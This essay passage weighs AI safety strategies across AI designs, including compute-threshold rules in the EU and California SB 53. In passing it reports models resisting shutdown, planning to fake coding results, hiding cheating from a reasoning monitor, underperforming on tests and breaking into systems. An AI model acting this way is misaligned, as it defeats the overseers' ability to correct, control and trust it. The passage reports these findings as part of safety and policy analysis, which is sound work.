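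He also gave extra weight to strong AI that arrives soon, because later researchers will have more time and help. He guessed that an hour of safety work matters perhaps ten times as much if strong AI comes within 15 years. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of coming that early, and known methods have a 40 percent chance of being the route if it does but only 10 percent if it comes later. The overall chance for known methods is 19 percent (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1). Counting the early cases ten times as much raises the weighted figure for known methods to 34 percent ((3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) ÷ 3.7).

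Some researchers at MIRI thought that nobody could make such a system safe without understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that showing that a problem has no solution is very hard. He added that if this one had none, people needed to know early, because they would have to rely on agreements not to build the system.

MIRI itself took up a similar line of work. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk about its second research agenda, assumed that future systems would probably look like more powerful versions of present ones. In that agenda, Taylor (2016) required any method to still work on far more capable systems. A method that fails once the AI discovers a certain fact or thinks of a certain strategy would not be good enough in the long run.

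### How the two bets look in 2026

Christiano was largely right about the kind of system safety researchers would face. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. A second network learned to predict the person's choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Developers later used the same method to turn pretrained language models into helpful assistants, including ChatGPT. The method worked on two very different kinds of system, which supports his view that safety work on one design often carries over to others.

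But the method did not solve the problem. OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face, and a person can't reward the better of two answers if she can't tell which it is. Christiano's bet has produced useful tools, but not the reliable approach he hoped researchers would find.

MIRI has since put policy and public communication ahead of research of any kind. Its chief executive, Malo (2024), quotes a 2020 judgement in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the research push of 2017 had "largely failed". That push was a separate, engineering-heavy programme, so the judgement doesn't apply to the 2014 theory. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also led some of MIRI's staff to think it more plausible that dangerous AGI would need few or no new algorithms. This brought them closer to Christiano's view of the route, but they remained much more pessimistic than he was about making AGI safe.

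The off switch is a good test of what the theory achieved. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a program that was about to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. Theorists had identified the problem ten years earlier, but researchers needed experiments on a real model to find a likely cause and a remedy. A clearer instruction also provides much less assurance than the guarantee Soares and Fallenstein wanted.

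Their theory was also less neutral between designs than it seemed. It mostly describes an agent with explicit goals and a model of the world, which fits a language model poorly. It would fit LeCun's planner better, which searches for the actions that bring it nearest to a stated goal. If strong AI comes from his design or a similar one, the 2014 agenda may be more useful than it looks now.

### Methods that need a language model

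Some of the most useful safety methods of 2026 depend on details of how current models are designed. Reasoning models write out their working, so developers can have another program read it and flag signs of cheating. OpenAI reported in 2025 that this method caught models planning to fake a result in a coding task. When the company penalised the models for writing such plans, they learned to cheat without writing them down.

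The written reasoning can also be incomplete. Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned the hint there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time. By Taylor's condition, reading a model's reasoning is a temporary measure, because it fails once the model can form a plan without writing it down.

The method could stop working much sooner if the design changes. A JEPA plans by comparing lists of numbers, so it leaves no sentences to read. Even a language model could stop producing readable reasoning if developers let it pass internal numbers instead of words from one step to the next, as researchers at Meta did in a 2024 experiment.

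Tests of dangerous abilities depend much less on the system's design. To find out whether a system can break into a computer network, an evaluator can give it a practice network and watch what it does. But evaluators usually assume that the model's parameters stay frozen, so that a result from March still holds for the copies people use in June. If a system kept learning, as Sutton wants, it could fail to break in during the test and learn how to do it later while in use, so evaluators would have to test it repeatedly.

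| Measure | A different learning design | A brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | works only if the system reasons in text | leaves private thoughts unread |
| Training on people's preferences | probably works with changes | resembles training a person |
| Probes of internal activity | need refitting to each network | could draw on neuroscience |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | work, but may need repeating | work, but the subject may hold back |
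| Limits on network access | work | work |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | work | work |

Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction for governments. They recommend technical staff, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends and forums for international coordination. They expect these to remain useful even if strong AI comes from a fundamentally different paradigm, but warn that many would not be ready in time if it arrived within the next few years. A government that expects strong AI soon may therefore get more from a narrow measure that works on today's models than from a general one that takes ten years to build.

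### Rules based on training compute

Regulators need some way to decide which of many thousands of AI models to examine. The European Union and a California law, SB 53, both use training compute, with thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

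Most of the duties the law places on covered companies would suit any AI design. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The law also sets up a way to report safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. However, the developer of a small brain-like AI would not have to comply.

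Better algorithms weaken any fixed line. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the European limit, and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. Two years later, a competitor could match the model with about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations (4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3²), less than half the limit. In general, a model that used C operations stays above a line T for this many years:

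years = ln(C/T) ÷ ln 3

The answer here is about 15 months. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would stay above California's threshold for one year and above the European threshold for about three years.

The threefold rate may not apply to small developers. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the efficiency gain appears only in large models, small developers will catch up more slowly, and the lines will last longer. But small developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computation. Distillation may partly explain such results. A count of the computation used to train the new model leaves out most of the computation used to train the stronger one.

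Regulators also have to decide whether the line should follow the leading models or a fixed ability. The largest training runs have been growing fourfold a year, so a line that singles out the leading models would have to rise from 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ in two years. To catch every model with a fixed ability, the line would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is lower by a factor of 144. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the aim is to single out the most advanced models. That is sensible if the main danger comes from new abilities, but such a line would miss models with an old ability that more and more people can afford to build.

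### Computation that the count leaves out

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the computation a model uses when answering could undermine these rules. Suppose that letting a model write 100 times as much reasoning improves its answers as much as ten times the training compute would. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ while staying below the European threshold. Whoever runs the model pays for the extra reasoning, so a rich customer could get abilities from it that the regulator never considered.

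Ord's argument depends on where developers spend the computation. If they use long reasoning to produce better training material or during reinforcement learning, much of that computation may count as training. Answer-time computation also has an advantage for regulators. If a dangerous ability costs thousands of dollars per answer, few people can use it at first, and those who run it need large amounts of hardware that others may notice.

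Routes that start from the brain fit these rules even less well. Byrnes's system would need thousands of times less computation than the European threshold. An emulation might need almost no training, because it would copy what a person had already learned. An emulation running at 10¹⁸ operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about four months, but a regulator would have to decide whether an emulated person's everyday life and learning count as training. California's definition also requires a broad set of training data, and one person's brain probably would not qualify.

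### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that regulators use them only to choose which models to examine more closely. Companies plan their computation well in advance, so they know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that they must notify the EU within two weeks of reaching it. Operations are also easy to count, the count is hard to dispute, and the threshold exempts nearly all universities and small firms. The European Commission estimated that training a model at the EU threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

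The European rule also provides ways to correct mistakes in both directions. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a company can use evidence about its model's abilities to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 51*, requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with changes such as better algorithms.

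California's rule for who is covered is harder to change. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust coverage and replaced it with an annual report that only makes recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the text of the law, which ETO's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, they acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

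Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown also defend the filter by arguing that large companies can use the same better algorithms as everyone else, so they will usually be the first to reach a new ability. Using the filter to monitor these companies gives society some warning before cheaper versions spread, about 15 months in the example above. This argument is good as long as strong AI comes from methods that improve with scale, but the filter gives no warning of a small project with a new method that large companies don't have.

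### Triggers based on ability

A rule based on what a system can do would cover any design. European law already contains one. Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities", and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. A brain-like system trained on a single processor could therefore fall under the law if it met the definition of a general-purpose model and somebody showed the Commission that it had these capabilities.

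But evaluators cannot test a system until it exists, so by the time they find a dangerous ability, a thief may have copied the system or it may have acted on its own. Sarma and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have access before release, though even this comes after much of the training. They add that a new ability does not always change the real danger, because an attacker may face practical obstacles that the test leaves out.

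Tests can also miss abilities. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with the standard one, so an evaluator who had tried only the standard harness would have badly underestimated what the model could do. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to look for a better harness. Some models may also do worse on purpose when they detect a test.

A sensible law would use both kinds of trigger. Regulators would use training compute to choose which developers' systems to test, and the results to determine what those developers have to do. To cover small projects, the law could also require every developer to report a system that passes a listed test, however little compute it used. That would still depend on small laboratories running the test and reporting the result honestly, so whistleblower protection matters more for small projects than for large ones.

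### Favouring one route

If some routes are safer than others, governments and donors could try to influence which one comes first. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considered whether brain emulation should come before other kinds of AI. An emulation might keep human motives, people might understand it better, and the transition might be slower. But emulation would not remove the later danger from AI, so people would have to survive two transitions. If AI came first and went well, a friendly superintelligence could presumably manage the arrival of emulation.

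Suppose that AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if it comes first. If emulation comes first, suppose that it carries a 10 percent risk and that AI then carries a 15 percent risk, because emulated researchers have helped to prepare for it. The chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 percent, so the emulation path carries a total risk of 23.5 percent, compared with 20 percent if AI comes first. The two paths would be equally safe if emulation reduced the later risk from AI to about 11 percent (1 − 0.8 ÷ 0.9).

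Bostrom also worried that work on emulation would produce brain-like AI instead. Researchers might learn enough about the cortex to build a powerful machine but not enough to control it. If there is a 30 percent chance of this, and such a machine carries a 30 percent risk, the total risk for the emulation path rises to about 25.5 percent (0.7 × 23.5 + 0.3 × 30). Even if emulated researchers could reduce the later risk from AI to 5 percent, the total would be about 19 percent, only slightly below the original 20.

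The result changes if AI is much more dangerous. Suppose AI carries a 90 percent risk, and emulated researchers could reduce it to 50 percent. The emulation path then carries a 55 percent risk. If there is again a 30 percent chance of getting brain-like AI instead, now with a 90 percent risk, the total risk is 65.5 percent, still far below 90 percent. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can therefore accept all of Bostrom's objections and still favour emulation.

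Malo reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both think people should enhance human intelligence, for example through emulation, and leave aligning AI to the smarter people who result. Soares adds that regulators would find it easier to tell when emulation had succeeded than when an AI was safe. This is plausible, since an emulation's friends could say whether they recognise the person. But a copy that passed this test could still change after years of running at high speed.

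Readers of Malo's post disagreed about how safe emulated people would be. One argued that even the nicest person could destroy everyone else by accident after millions of subjective years with superhuman abilities. Another suggested emulating many people with different values and improving them all slowly, so that none gained too much power over the rest. A third thought greater intelligence should also make people better at avoiding mistakes. These replies make emulation look safer than an AI with unknown motives, but they assume that whoever controls the computers will choose to go slowly.

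Timing is a more immediate obstacle, because a human emulation is probably decades away and many forecasters expect strong AI sooner. Extra money for brain scanning probably wouldn't change that order by itself. Supporters of emulation would also have to delay AI, so MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. One reader argued for training more emulation researchers now, so that they could use a pause well if one came. This would be fairly cheap because the field has fewer than 500 people. Work on scanning and error correction would also probably reveal less about how to build a brain-like AI than research on the cortex's learning rules.

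### Paying for several designs

Governments could instead support several designs without choosing among them. Nearly all the money now goes to one. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and warns that the United States risks pulling the rest of its economy into one giant bet on AGI. Investors committed about $3 billion to alternative designs that year, or about 0.5 percent of that sum.

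Brookings contrasts this with China, where companies also compete on efficiency, adoption, and robots and other physical products. American limits on chip exports forced part of that choice. The leading Chinese language models are mostly transformers with forms of attention that need less computation, so China is pursuing more uses of AI but not many more routes to strong AI.

One reason to fund several designs is that it would produce knowledge nobody has now. If the hardware lottery has held back a good idea, a public grant for suitable chips could reveal that. A country that had kept small teams working on other designs would also recover faster if scaling stalled, since training researchers takes years. And safety researchers could study each design while its systems were still weak, when mistakes would do the least harm.

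Having more routes makes strong AI more likely to arrive soon, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks society is unprepared, though people who want strong AI quickly will welcome it. Safety researchers also have to study more designs. If a hundred researchers are divided equally among four designs, only 25 will be working on the one that gets there first.

Finding a safer design would not be enough either, because companies would still have to choose to use it. If it were slower or more expensive, they might stay with the riskier one unless a law or an agreement stopped them.

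A reasonable compromise is to fund alternative designs as research, include safety work from the start, and require a separate decision before anyone scales them up. For most designs, this would provide much of the knowledge with little of the risk. It would fail for the kind of system Byrnes expects, because a research grant could pay for building the full system.
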